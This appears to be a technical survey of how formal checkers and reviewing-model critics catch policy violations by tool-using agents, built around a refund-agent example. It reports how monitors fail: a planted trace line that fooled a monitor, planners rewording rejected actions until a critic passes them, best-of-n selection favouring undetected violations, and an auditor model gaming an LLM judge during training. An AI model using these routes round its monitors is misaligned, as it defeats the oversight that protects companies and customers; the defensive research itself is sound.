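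CaMeLoT can also check some liveness properties, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close any ticket it opens. A gate cannot enforce this rule by blocking actions, but CaMeLoT can reject a program that has a path on which the ticket stays open. It leaves rules about concrete values to CaMeL at run time, which would include the $500 refund limit whenever the program has to look up the amounts. CaMeLoT can wrongly block programs with loops, because its model of the program includes repetitions that would never happen in practice.

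If an agent revises its plan partway through a task, the plan needs to be checked again. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes testing every new or changed subgoal against the task the user originally approved. In 96 constructed cases, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 where the plan had drifted from the task, and completed the other 48.

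### Rules about history need a trustworthy trace

CaMeL can label values reliably because its interpreter handles every value. A monitor that has only a record of the run must infer where each value came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested such a monitor in October 2026 on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of attacks that spread the harm over several ordinary-looking tool calls.

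The researchers used an existing monitor, MonPoly, with five general rules. Each rule required approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out. The rules caught 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. Two other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so a fault in MonPoly probably did not cause the errors.

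The main problem was that AgentDojo's recorded runs contain no approvals, because the user speaks only once, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, as a simple list of keywords would have. In 52.5% of τ-bench's recorded runs, by contrast, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

A more specific rule, which flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data, worked better. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced the false alarm rate on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across a much larger set of runs by other models.

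The researchers then attacked this rule by adding one line to the recorded text, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged before. A similar line defeated a rule about email recipients in 99% of cases. Rules like these are only as reliable as the recorded history they check, and an attacker can write part of that history. A critic that accepts a customer's claim about a manager's approval has the same weakness.

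The fix was to accept a recipient as known only if a lookup that the agent had actually made returned the name. This stopped all the tested attacks without changing detection or false alarms. It would not stop an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four kinds of weakness its evidence has, such as a narrow setting or reliance on a single study.

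Seven of the nine claims received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. The two claims rated "Moderate" are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that models usually translate requirements into grammatically correct temporal logic. Neither is about how well a checker stops violations.

The claim that formal checkers achieve 100% compliance in restricted domains rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, and is one of the seven claims rated "Very Low". The rating applies to the measured figure, not to Agent-C's proof, but it is a good reason not to expect 100% compliance from other systems or in settings where the proof's assumptions might fail.

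One person did the review's original screening, and a repeated search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. The review also lists Agent-C's overhead as unreported, although the Agent-C paper gives running times.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no approach combines five properties: soundness, completeness (checking the whole plan, including later actions), scalability to long tasks, rules that faithfully express what people meant, and no loss of usefulness. LeanGuard and CaMeLoT appeared after the review's main search, but neither combines all five. LeanGuard has the stronger proof, but it checks one call at a time, and its rules covered only part of the written policy. CaMeLoT checks every path through a program, but only if the planner can write that program in advance.

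## Can a reviewing model miss violations that a formal checker would catch?

A reviewing model can miss violations that a formal checker would catch, provided a correct rule covers them. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the critic missed at least 21 violations that VIGIL caught, although the two did almost equally well on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. The gap seems widest for violations that depend on several events, as in Plan A.

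### Three permitted amounts

A critic that reviews each of Plan A's refunds separately would find that $180, $190 and $160 are each within the $500 limit. A more capable model would also miss that the refunds total $530, because it would be given only one refund at a time.

Suppose the critic receives only the call refund(c, 160). The customer may have received nothing so far today, in which case the refund is acceptable, or $370, in which case it breaks the rule. The critic's prompt is the same in both cases. If the critic blocks this prompt with probability q, it misses the violation with probability 1 − q and blocks the acceptable refund with probability q. For this pair of cases,

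miss rate + false block rate = (1 − q) + q = 1

A coin toss gives the same sum, and only more information can lower it. A formal checker that received only the last call would have the same problem. The actual checker catches Plan A because it stores the day's total in a variable.

Rules about the order of actions have the same structure. He and colleagues describe a run in which an unguarded agent had to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which the cancellation policy favours, and then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had already flown. The run received full marks on the benchmark because the reservations ended up cancelled. A critic that received only the last calls would see a business-class reservation and a request to cancel it, which looks fine. The run was a violation because of the earlier upgrade and the missing check.

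Missing events are particularly hard for a reviewing model to notice. To conclude that the agent never checked the flight status, the model has to read everything the agent did and find no such check. A formal rule requires an earlier check on the same reservation, and the call fails if the trace does not contain one.

### Counting over a long trace

A critic that receives the whole trace has the information it needs, but it still has to put the events in order and add up the amounts. *VerAct* (Nguyen, ICLR 2026) found that language models often fail at this. In its system, a language model proposes each action and a symbolic layer checks it against constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and required earlier steps. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system completed 80.1% of its tasks and violated no constraints. Guardrails that generate code achieved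 15.4%.

When the models verified their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the drop to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. Almost all of it therefore came from ordering events and adding numbers, which an automaton and a few lines of code can do exactly. The 41% is not a miss rate, since a verifier can also lower performance by refusing acceptable actions.

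A critic probably misses more violations in long traces. An automaton needs no more memory for a long trace than for a short one, but a critic rereads the trace for each decision and has to pick out the events that matter. A rule that relates two events could involve any of 45 pairs in a trace of ten calls, and any of 19,900 pairs in a trace of 200. The Judges that Hariharan and colleagues tested on household plans missed problems involving steps that were far apart.

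It is less clear how quickly misses increase with length, because longer tasks also differ from short ones in other ways. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues warn that length is a poor guide to difficulty. In their planning tasks, some long plans only repeated a simple pattern, while some short ones required careful reasoning about steps that interfered with each other.

A developer can help the critic by having ordinary code calculate the total first. If the prompt states that the customer has already received $370 today, the critic only has to do one addition and one comparison. But by then the code has done most of the checking, and it could do the rest as well.

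### The wording of the policy

Critics' verdicts also depend on how a policy is written. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) held an agent's recorded behaviour fixed and rewrote the safety policy without changing its meaning. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three human checkers all agreed that it preserved six features, including the strength of each obligation and the list of exceptions.

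Language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so the researchers first measured how often that happened. The last three columns of the table give the changes in verdict beyond this baseline, in percentage points. A negative number means that the verdict changed less often after the rewrite than when the same prompt was run again.

| Judge | Changes on an identical rerun | Sentences restructured | Synonyms substituted | Exceptions moved to the front |
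|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

For the refund agent, moving the exceptions could mean listing them before the limit, instead of writing "refund at most $500 unless a manager approves". With DeepSeek V3.2, such edits changed about one verdict in eleven beyond the baseline. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

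The judges did take the policy into account. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from "unsafe" to "safe". But the judges also reacted to edits that should have made no difference.

A changed verdict shows that the judge was inconsistent, but the mistake could be a false block rather than a miss. The test set also contained many cases on which human labels differed, so the rates may be lower on ordinary traffic. Even so, a company that tests its critic with one wording of a policy and later rewords the policy cannot assume that the measured miss rate still applies.

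How a formula is written does not affect a formal checker's verdict, because logically equivalent formulas accept exactly the same traces. The policy's wording can still affect how a person or model translates it into a formula, but this translation happens once, and someone can inspect the result before the agent issues its first refund.

### Errors shared with the planner

A critic is most useful when it is right in the cases where the planner is wrong. Suppose a planner fails to count gift card refunds towards the daily limit, which causes a violation in 5% of its tasks, and a critic makes the same mistake in 10% of tasks. If the two errors are independent, a violation gets through in 0.5% of tasks. If the critic instead makes the mistake in 60% of the tasks where the planner commits the violation, violations get through in 3% of tasks, six times as often. Testing the critic on randomly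 chosen cases would not reveal the difference, because its overall error rate could be 10% either way.

Some of the overlap comes from models reviewing their own work. Khullar and colleagues found that when GPT-5 rated its own code patches in the conversation where it had written them, its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

Using a reviewing model from another developer reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy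 alone produces.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

More recently, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All of them graded the same 5,003 items, which humans had also judged. On the items where one decision model made its most confident errors, the language models made the same error 96.0% of the time, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

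More expensive models from the same developers made the same errors, so sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model improved results only slightly. The best such arrangement beat the strongest single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

These judges were grading essays, chatbot replies and similar material, not agents' actions. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the human labels, because when a label is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same error. The results are still a strong reason not to multiply two models' error rates and treat the product as the risk that both are wrong.

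A formal checker usually fails for different reasons, such as a missing rule or a wrong description of a tool, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the planner's. This advantage shrinks if a language model writes the rules and nobody reviews them, because a misunderstanding it shares with the planner can then end up in the specification.

### What retries do to a miss rate

If a critic misses a violation with probability m, and its errors on n attempts are independent, the probability that at least one attempt passes is

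1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 17% that auto mode missed in Anthropic's March test and to the 7% that Apollo Research measured after Anthropic strengthened the critic.

| Violating attempts | At a 17% miss rate | At a 7% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 30% |
| 10 | 84% | 52% |

For a sound checker with a correct rule, every entry would be zero.

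Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability can be lower or higher than these figures. It is lower if some violations are consistently hard to detect. In the extreme case, the critic always misses the same 17% of violations and always catches the rest. A planner that proposes the same violation three times then succeeds 17% of the time, because all three attempts get the same result.

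More generally, let M be the critic's miss rate for a particular violation, which varies from one violation to another and averages m. If the critic's errors are independent once M is fixed, the probability of a pass is

1 − E[(1 − M)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The inequality holds because (1 − x)ⁿ is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average x (Jensen's inequality). Repeated review helps only to a limited extent, because a second or third review catches few more of the hardest violations.

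The probability is higher than in the table if the planner changes its proposal after each objection. Suppose the planner rewords a bad refund in response to the critic's feedback, and the miss rate rises from 17% on the first attempt to 30% on the second and 50% on the third. The probability that at least one of the three attempts passes is then 1 − 0.83 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 71%. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the planner keeps trying variations until one passes.

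The critic's feedback lowers the risk of a missed violation when it leads the planner to an acceptable plan. The critic's miss rate on a fixed list of actions therefore does not determine this risk, and a developer has to measure it over complete runs with the planner included.

### Choosing the plan the critic likes best

Developers sometimes generate several plans and run the one that a critic scores highest. This works well as long as a high score means a good plan. But choosing the highest score also favors plans that the critic overrates.

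Suppose 2% of a planner's candidate plans contain a violation that the critic cannot detect, and the critic scores these plans above all others because they skip a tedious verification step. If the company runs the first plan it gets, the risk of running a plan with the violation is 2%. If it generates 50 plans and runs the highest-scoring one, the risk rises to about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), the probability that at least one of the 50 contains the violation. If the critic scored these plans the same as acceptable ones, the risk would stay near 2%.

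Training a planner on the critic's verdicts can have a similar effect, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observed this with a critic's false alarms in *PROBE*. They trained a small model, the auditor, to play a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break company policies. The auditor's reward depended partly on a language-model judge that looked for violations of four of the 20 policies.

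One of the four policies required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Under one training method, the number of violations of this policy flagged by the judge rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a deterministic check of the tool calls confirmed none of them. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the judge wrongly flagged as violations. A second training method, which used the ranking of rewards but not their size, did not show this increase.

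In that experiment, the reward was for being flagged. Rewarding a planner for approval would instead push it towards violations the critic misses. Training against a formal checker can likewise find gaps in the rules, but it cannot produce a plan that passes a sound checker while breaking a rule the checker enforces.

### A judge that flagged almost everything

Critics also flag violations that aren't there, which affects how to read their miss rates. Mishra and colleagues compared their judge with two people, who labelled 208 cases covering the four judged policies. The two people disagreed on one case, and the table gives the other 207.

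| | People found a violation | People found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flagged** | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| **Judge did not flag** | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| **Total** | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while people flagged 20%. It missed 4 of the 42 real violations, or about 10%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. But it also flagged 73% of the cases in which people found nothing wrong. Flagging 77% of cases at random would have missed about 10 of the 42 violations, which means much of the judge's low miss rate came from flagging most cases.

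In an earlier test, repeated runs of the judge had given the same label more than 90% of the time, but its labels matched the people's on only 39.6% of cases. Getting the same answer from a critic twice is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

The judge did worst on the rule about confirming changes, where none of its flags matched the human labels. The agent almost never changed a booking in these conversations, so there was almost nothing to confirm. A formal version of the rule applies only when the agent calls a tool that changes a booking, and it was never triggered. A policy requiring the agent to mention premium options when they were available depends more on meaning, and 65% of the judge's flags on that policy were correct.

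The two people also wrote the study, and the sample covers only four policies with one judge. The result does not show that critics in general flag too much, and Anthropic's 0.4% false block rate on ordinary traffic is a clear counterexample to that claim.

### Adding a critic to a running agent

He and colleagues tested a critic and a formal monitor on the same 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 tasks that involved files, documents and terminals. The critic came from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and the same model served as agent and critic. The table gives the number of rule violations without a critic and then with one. With Soteria, which includes the formal monitor, there were no violations in any group.

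| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 → 23 | 25 → 28 | 42 → 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 → 25 | 13 → 13 | 32 → 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 → 23 | 16 → 12 | 33 → 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 11 | 17 → 16 | 34 → 23 |

Across all 12 combinations, total violations fell 18%, from 305 to 249. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, violations averaged 30.6 without a critic, 21.2 with one, and 4.4 with AgentSpec's simpler rules.

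This comparison favours the formal checker. Soteria's own rules decided what counted as a violation, so its monitor was almost certain to score zero. He and colleagues list the critic's inputs as the proposed call, its arguments and the full written policy, with no record of earlier calls. Many of the rules require an earlier lookup or check, and a critic without that record cannot tell whether it took place. All four models also ran at a low reasoning setting. The results are good evidence that a critic added in this simple way leaves most rule violations in place, but they do not establish how well a critic would do with the full record.

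In experiments published in October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the critic more information. They ran 1,800 episodes on 50 tasks, including deliveries, server management and hospital beds. A PDDL model hidden from the agents determined whether each action was possible. In 600 of the episodes, agents acted step by step, and a third of these agents had a critic. The critic was a separate call to the agent's own model and reviewed each action with the complete history of the run.

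Adding the critic did not improve on the basic agent with any of the four models:

| Model | Tasks solved, basic agent | Tasks solved, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0.0% |

On solvable tasks, 67% of the basic agent's attempts ended with an impossible action, compared with 66% for agents with a critic. The critic's objections used up the agent's limited calls, so the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The agents with a critic also used 1.8 times as many tokens.

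With only 40 solvable tasks per model, a difference had to exceed 20 percentage points to be statistically reliable, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. But the rate of impossible actions barely changed over 160 attempts of each kind, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

The critic failed partly because it could not look anything up. The agents checked the current state before only about 7% of their actions, so the critic often had to judge an action from the same incomplete history that had misled the agent. Retries had little chance to help, because a single missed violation ended the run.

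The models are old. The two OpenAI models are snapshots from July and August 2024, the Gemini 2.0 models are from a similar generation, and the researchers deliberately chose models without extended reasoning. They also cite earlier planning research, which found that self-critique made plans worse while sound external verifiers improved them, but that research is mainly of historical interest because it used even older models. The experiment by He and colleagues used newer models, but even with Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, adding a critic left the airline violations at 11.

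### Whether better models will solve this

Defenders of critics can fairly reply that critics improve with every generation of models, while a rule stays as its author wrote it. Several results support them. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, rewording caused a statistically reliable problem overall for every smaller judge except GPT-5.4-mini, while the most capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes. Apollo's second round of attacks on auto mode succeeded less often than its first. Newer models also make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and a critic that can run code can use it for arithmetic.

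Defenders can add that the comparison leaves out what critics do best. He et al. wrote rules only for requirements that a checker can enforce from the tool calls, then counted violations of those rules. That count would not include Plan B, which breaks none of the company's rules, but a critic that has read the conversation might catch it.

The second point is right, and it is the main reason to keep a critic. The first is only partly right. A better model can follow a long trace more accurately, but it cannot work out the day's refund total from a call that does not contain it. Planners also improve along with critics. If the two make increasingly similar mistakes, as the work on correlated errors suggests, the remaining violations will be the ones the critic is least likely to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol also still changed 6.3% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again.

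### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give the reviewing model and the formal checker the same cases, so it should use recorded plans instead of separate runs of the agent. The recordings should include acceptable plans as well as violations. Some of the violations should be ones that no written rule covers, because otherwise the test would be limited to violations that the formal checker has rules for.

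Both checks also need the same information. If the formal checker can query the refund ledger, the critic should receive the same entries, along with the full trace and the written policy. Otherwise, the test measures access to data as well as the method of checking. Testing the critic with and without the trace would show how much of the gap between the critic and the checker comes from missing information rather than faulty reasoning.

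The last requirement is ground truth that depends on neither check. People who built neither system should label each plan against the company's written policy before seeing either verdict. The formal rules cannot serve as the standard because they may be wrong. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. A critic's verdicts are no better as a standard, given the 121 false alarms in the flight-booking study.

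The most useful result of such a test would be the number of violations that each check caught alone. Suppose that, among several hundred violations, the formal checker caught 30 that the critic missed, and the critic caught 12 that the checker missed. If the two checks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The formal checker would be better on these cases, but a company that used it alone would miss the 12 that only the critic caught.

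## What can a formally verified plan still get wrong?

In Plan B, the refund agent verifies a customer, reads her orders and refunds one of them. Suppose she wrote that her kettle arrived cracked, but the agent refunded a $60 lamp she had no complaint about. The plan breaks none of the company's three rules, so a formal checker passes it. But the customer has not been refunded for the kettle, and the company has refunded a lamp that worked.

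The checker's proof is about a model. Let M(π, s₀) be the set of traces that the model of the actions allows when the agent carries out plan π from the starting state s₀, and let φ be the rules. The checker proves that

τ ⊨ φ for every τ ∈ M(π, s₀)

where τ ⊨ φ means that the trace τ satisfies the rules. The company wants to know whether it would accept what actually happens. The proof settles this only if the real trace belongs to M(π, s₀) and the company would accept every trace that satisfies φ.

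A verified plan can still go wrong in four ways. An unacceptable trace can satisfy φ because nobody wrote the requirement down, or because a rule doesn't mean what its author intended. The real trace can fall outside M(π, s₀) because the model describes an action wrongly, or because s₀ contains false or outdated facts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, describes similar gaps in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality.

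### A requirement nobody wrote down

Probably nobody at the company thought to write a rule against refunding an order the customer never complained about, since a human employee wouldn't need one.

Adding the rule takes more than one line. The model of the refund tool that was enough to catch Plan A records only a customer and an amount, refund(c, x), so it cannot express any rule about which order the agent refunds. The company first has to add the order o to the action. Then it can require that

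□(refund(c, o, x) → ◇⁻ complaint(c, o))

But no tool produces the event complaint(c, o). A person or a model has to read the customer's message and decide that "the thing for boiling water leaks" is a complaint about the kettle. If a model records a complaint about the lamp instead, the checker passes Plan B again, this time because the recorded fact is false. The new rule still helps, because the company can now get that fact more reliably, for example from a form on which the customer ticks the order.

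The rules would still omit other requirements. The customer may have wanted a replacement rather than a refund, and no rule stops the agent from refunding the same kettle again tomorrow. Nobody can prove that a list of rules is complete without a full statement of what the company wants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, and only level 7 encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties, like the company's three, are at level 3.

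### A rule with the wrong meaning

The precondition that caught Plan A allows a refund if

approved(c) or total(c) + x ≤ 500

This formula contains a mistake. If a manager approves a total of $530 for one customer, approved(c) becomes true and the limit no longer applies to that customer, so a refund of $5,000 would also pass. It would pass tomorrow too, because no action makes approved(c) false again. The company meant each approval to cover a particular amount on a particular day. A better version is total(c) + x ≤ max(500, limit(c)), where limit(c) is the total that a manager has approved for today.

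"Day" is also ambiguous. If it means a calendar day, the agent can refund $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later. Someone has to decide whether the company accepts that.

Testing the checker on Plan A would reveal neither problem, since Plan A involves no approval and takes place on a single day.

### A wrong model of the actions

Suppose the payment service is slow, and the refund tool returns a timeout error after the money has left. If the checker's model treats every error as a failed refund, the agent can try again. The customer then receives $180 twice, while the checker's total is still $180. The rule and the starting facts were right, but the tool did something the model doesn't allow for.

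The safeguard from He and colleagues aborts a run when a result doesn't match the tool's declared behaviour, so it would not help if a timeout is one of the declared results. The company could instead have the model count a timed-out refund as paid until the ledger shows whether it was. That would protect the limit but wrongly block some refunds.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include such errors in a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that a checker has proved safe is really safe with probability at least

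(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, the bound is about 95% for a plan of five actions but only 37% for a plan of 100. It is useful only if somebody can estimate ε, which is difficult for errors nobody has thought of.

The model is harder to get right when the actions are physical. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* presents a benchmark of 200 scenarios in which agents plan for devices such as self-driving cars and insulin pumps, and a simulator checks each complete plan before any of it runs. An insulin plan that passes is safe for the simulated patient, but its safety for a real patient depends on how closely the simulator matches that person's body.

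### False or stale facts

Suppose an employee refunds a customer $400 by phone in the morning, and the phone team's records reach the main ledger overnight. At noon the checker reads a refund total of $0 from the ledger and allows the agent to refund another $300, so the customer has now received $700. The rule and the model of the refund tool are both correct, and the checker would have blocked the second refund if the ledger had been up to date.

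An attacker can also introduce false facts deliberately. In the monitoring experiment on recorded banking runs, a single planted line of text made an attacker's account look like a known recipient.

### How well language models write formal rules

Researchers can measure how often a language model gets the meaning wrong when it translates a company's policy into logic. The best-known figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 planning problems described in English. The problems are set in three simple worlds, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint tiles. The model receives the PDDL description of the actions and has to write only the starting state and the goal.

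Judging the answers is not straightforward, because many different PDDL files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, added any goal facts that the file left implicit, and tested whether the graph matched the reference once object names were ignored. For GPT-4o, the results were:

- 96.1% of its problems were well formed.
- 94.4% had a solution.
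- 24.8% were correct.

In about 70% of cases, then, a planner could find a plan and a validator could confirm it, but the plan would solve a different problem from the one described. The best model the researchers trained for the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

These figures understate how well GPT-4o understood the descriptions. Many of its errors came from adding object types that the action files didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types. The models are also from 2024. In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues still relied on this range, 24.8% to 34.2%, when they called specification the bottleneck of the whole field.

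GPT-4o also did badly on real engineering requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested it on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and the model produced a correct temporal formula for 49 (44%). In one error, it treated "unless" as a simple negation when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

"Unless" is also easy to mistranslate in the refund policy "at most $500 unless a manager approves", where neither a simple negation nor "until" gives the rule the company wants. If approval is an event in the trace, the negation allows a larger refund only at the exact moment of approval, which in practice blocks every such refund. "Until" permanently removes the limit once a manager approves.

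Newer models seem considerably better at translating short requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for specification writers.

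One of their measures, pass@k, needs careful reading. It is the probability that at least one of k translations is correct. If c of n translations are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets two translations out of five right has a pass@1 of 40% but a pass@3 of 90%. The higher figure matters only to someone who can recognise the correct formula among the three, and a company that can't write the rule itself may not be able to.

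In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), models wrote PDDL to plan how to make a molecule from simpler ones. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every problem when the work was split into stages, but every model scored 0% when it had to go directly from a molecule's text notation to PDDL. Even when the files were valid, the models matched ingredients to products less accurately as the number of reactions grew.

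The *Planetarium* pattern, in which a problem passes every check but is still wrong, has not gone away either. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built a system that accepts a problem only if all of these hold:

- A parser can read it.
- It fits the description of the actions.
- A planner finds a plan.
- The validator VAL confirms the plan.
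- A critic finds that the problem matches the English description.

If a check fails, the model gets feedback and has up to two attempts to repair the problem. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as both writer and critic. Accepted problems could still have the wrong starting state or goal, or optimise the wrong quantity. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern. Acceptance rates were often high, but agreement with the reference varied more, especially for problems with numbers and durations. The refund limit is also a numerical rule.

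For some of these problems, Rosa and colleagues could compare only the structure of the two files, so an equivalent problem written differently might have counted as a mismatch. But their result still shows that a critic and a validator together don't guarantee a faithful translation.

### What an F1 score of 96.3% leaves unchecked

A language model can also translate the plan itself. In October 2025, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested this on puzzles from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks. The model receives an English description of the actions, the goal and a proposed plan, and writes two things:

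1. A state model, with a yes-or-no variable for each fact, conditions and effects for each action, and a counter that keeps the actions in order.
2. A temporal formula stating that the goal eventually holds.

The model checker NuSMV then determines whether the state model satisfies the formula. For comparison, the researchers asked the language model directly whether the plan was valid.

The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of passed plans that were valid and recall R is the share of valid plans that passed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and verdict counts.

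| Method | F1 | Unusable translations | Invalid plans passed | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 96.3% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.65% | – | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 51.5% | 34.6% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.0% | – | 3% | 32% |

Both models did better without the formal checker, and GPT-5 was also about three times as fast without it. The model can make a new error each time it translates a plan, whereas a company that writes its rules once can correct them once. Short puzzles are also unusually easy for a critic to judge directly.

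The 96.3% figure overstates performance because Ramani and colleagues left unusable translations out of the score. Counting them as errors would lower GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV from 95.9% to about 89%.

More importantly, the score only measures whether the verdict was right. A state model that leaves out one of an action's conditions still gives the right verdict on every plan that meets that condition. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's state model passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Because GPT-5 writes both the state model and the goal, one misunderstanding can affect both. If it translated the customer's request into the goal "eventually, a refund", refunding the lamp would satisfy that goal.

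The test also could not reveal a wrong model of the world or a false starting fact, because the puzzle was defined entirely by its English description. At a real company, the refund tool and the ledger may behave differently from their descriptions.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers have argued about these gaps on a much larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI, with three components:

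- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

A gate on the refund tool is a small example. The proposal also extends to systems such as power grids and DNA synthesis machines, where the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

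Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proofs ruled out certain internal faults in the program but didn't cover the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

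Dickson argues that proofs about living things are even further out of reach. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements of the particular body to start from.

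*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that the model does not have to be precise, as long as it includes everything that might happen. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. This is the same over-approximation that lets a checker handle a script it cannot fully analyse, and it has the same drawback of rejecting some acceptable cases, which here would include some useful gene therapies.

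That is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee requires a complete simulation. But it proves only that a virus cannot enter cells, and the DNA sequence could still be harmful. Dickson had mentioned that someone could insert the sequence directly into a cell with gene-editing tools. A rule about viral entry does not cover that, just as the refund limit does not cover Plan B.

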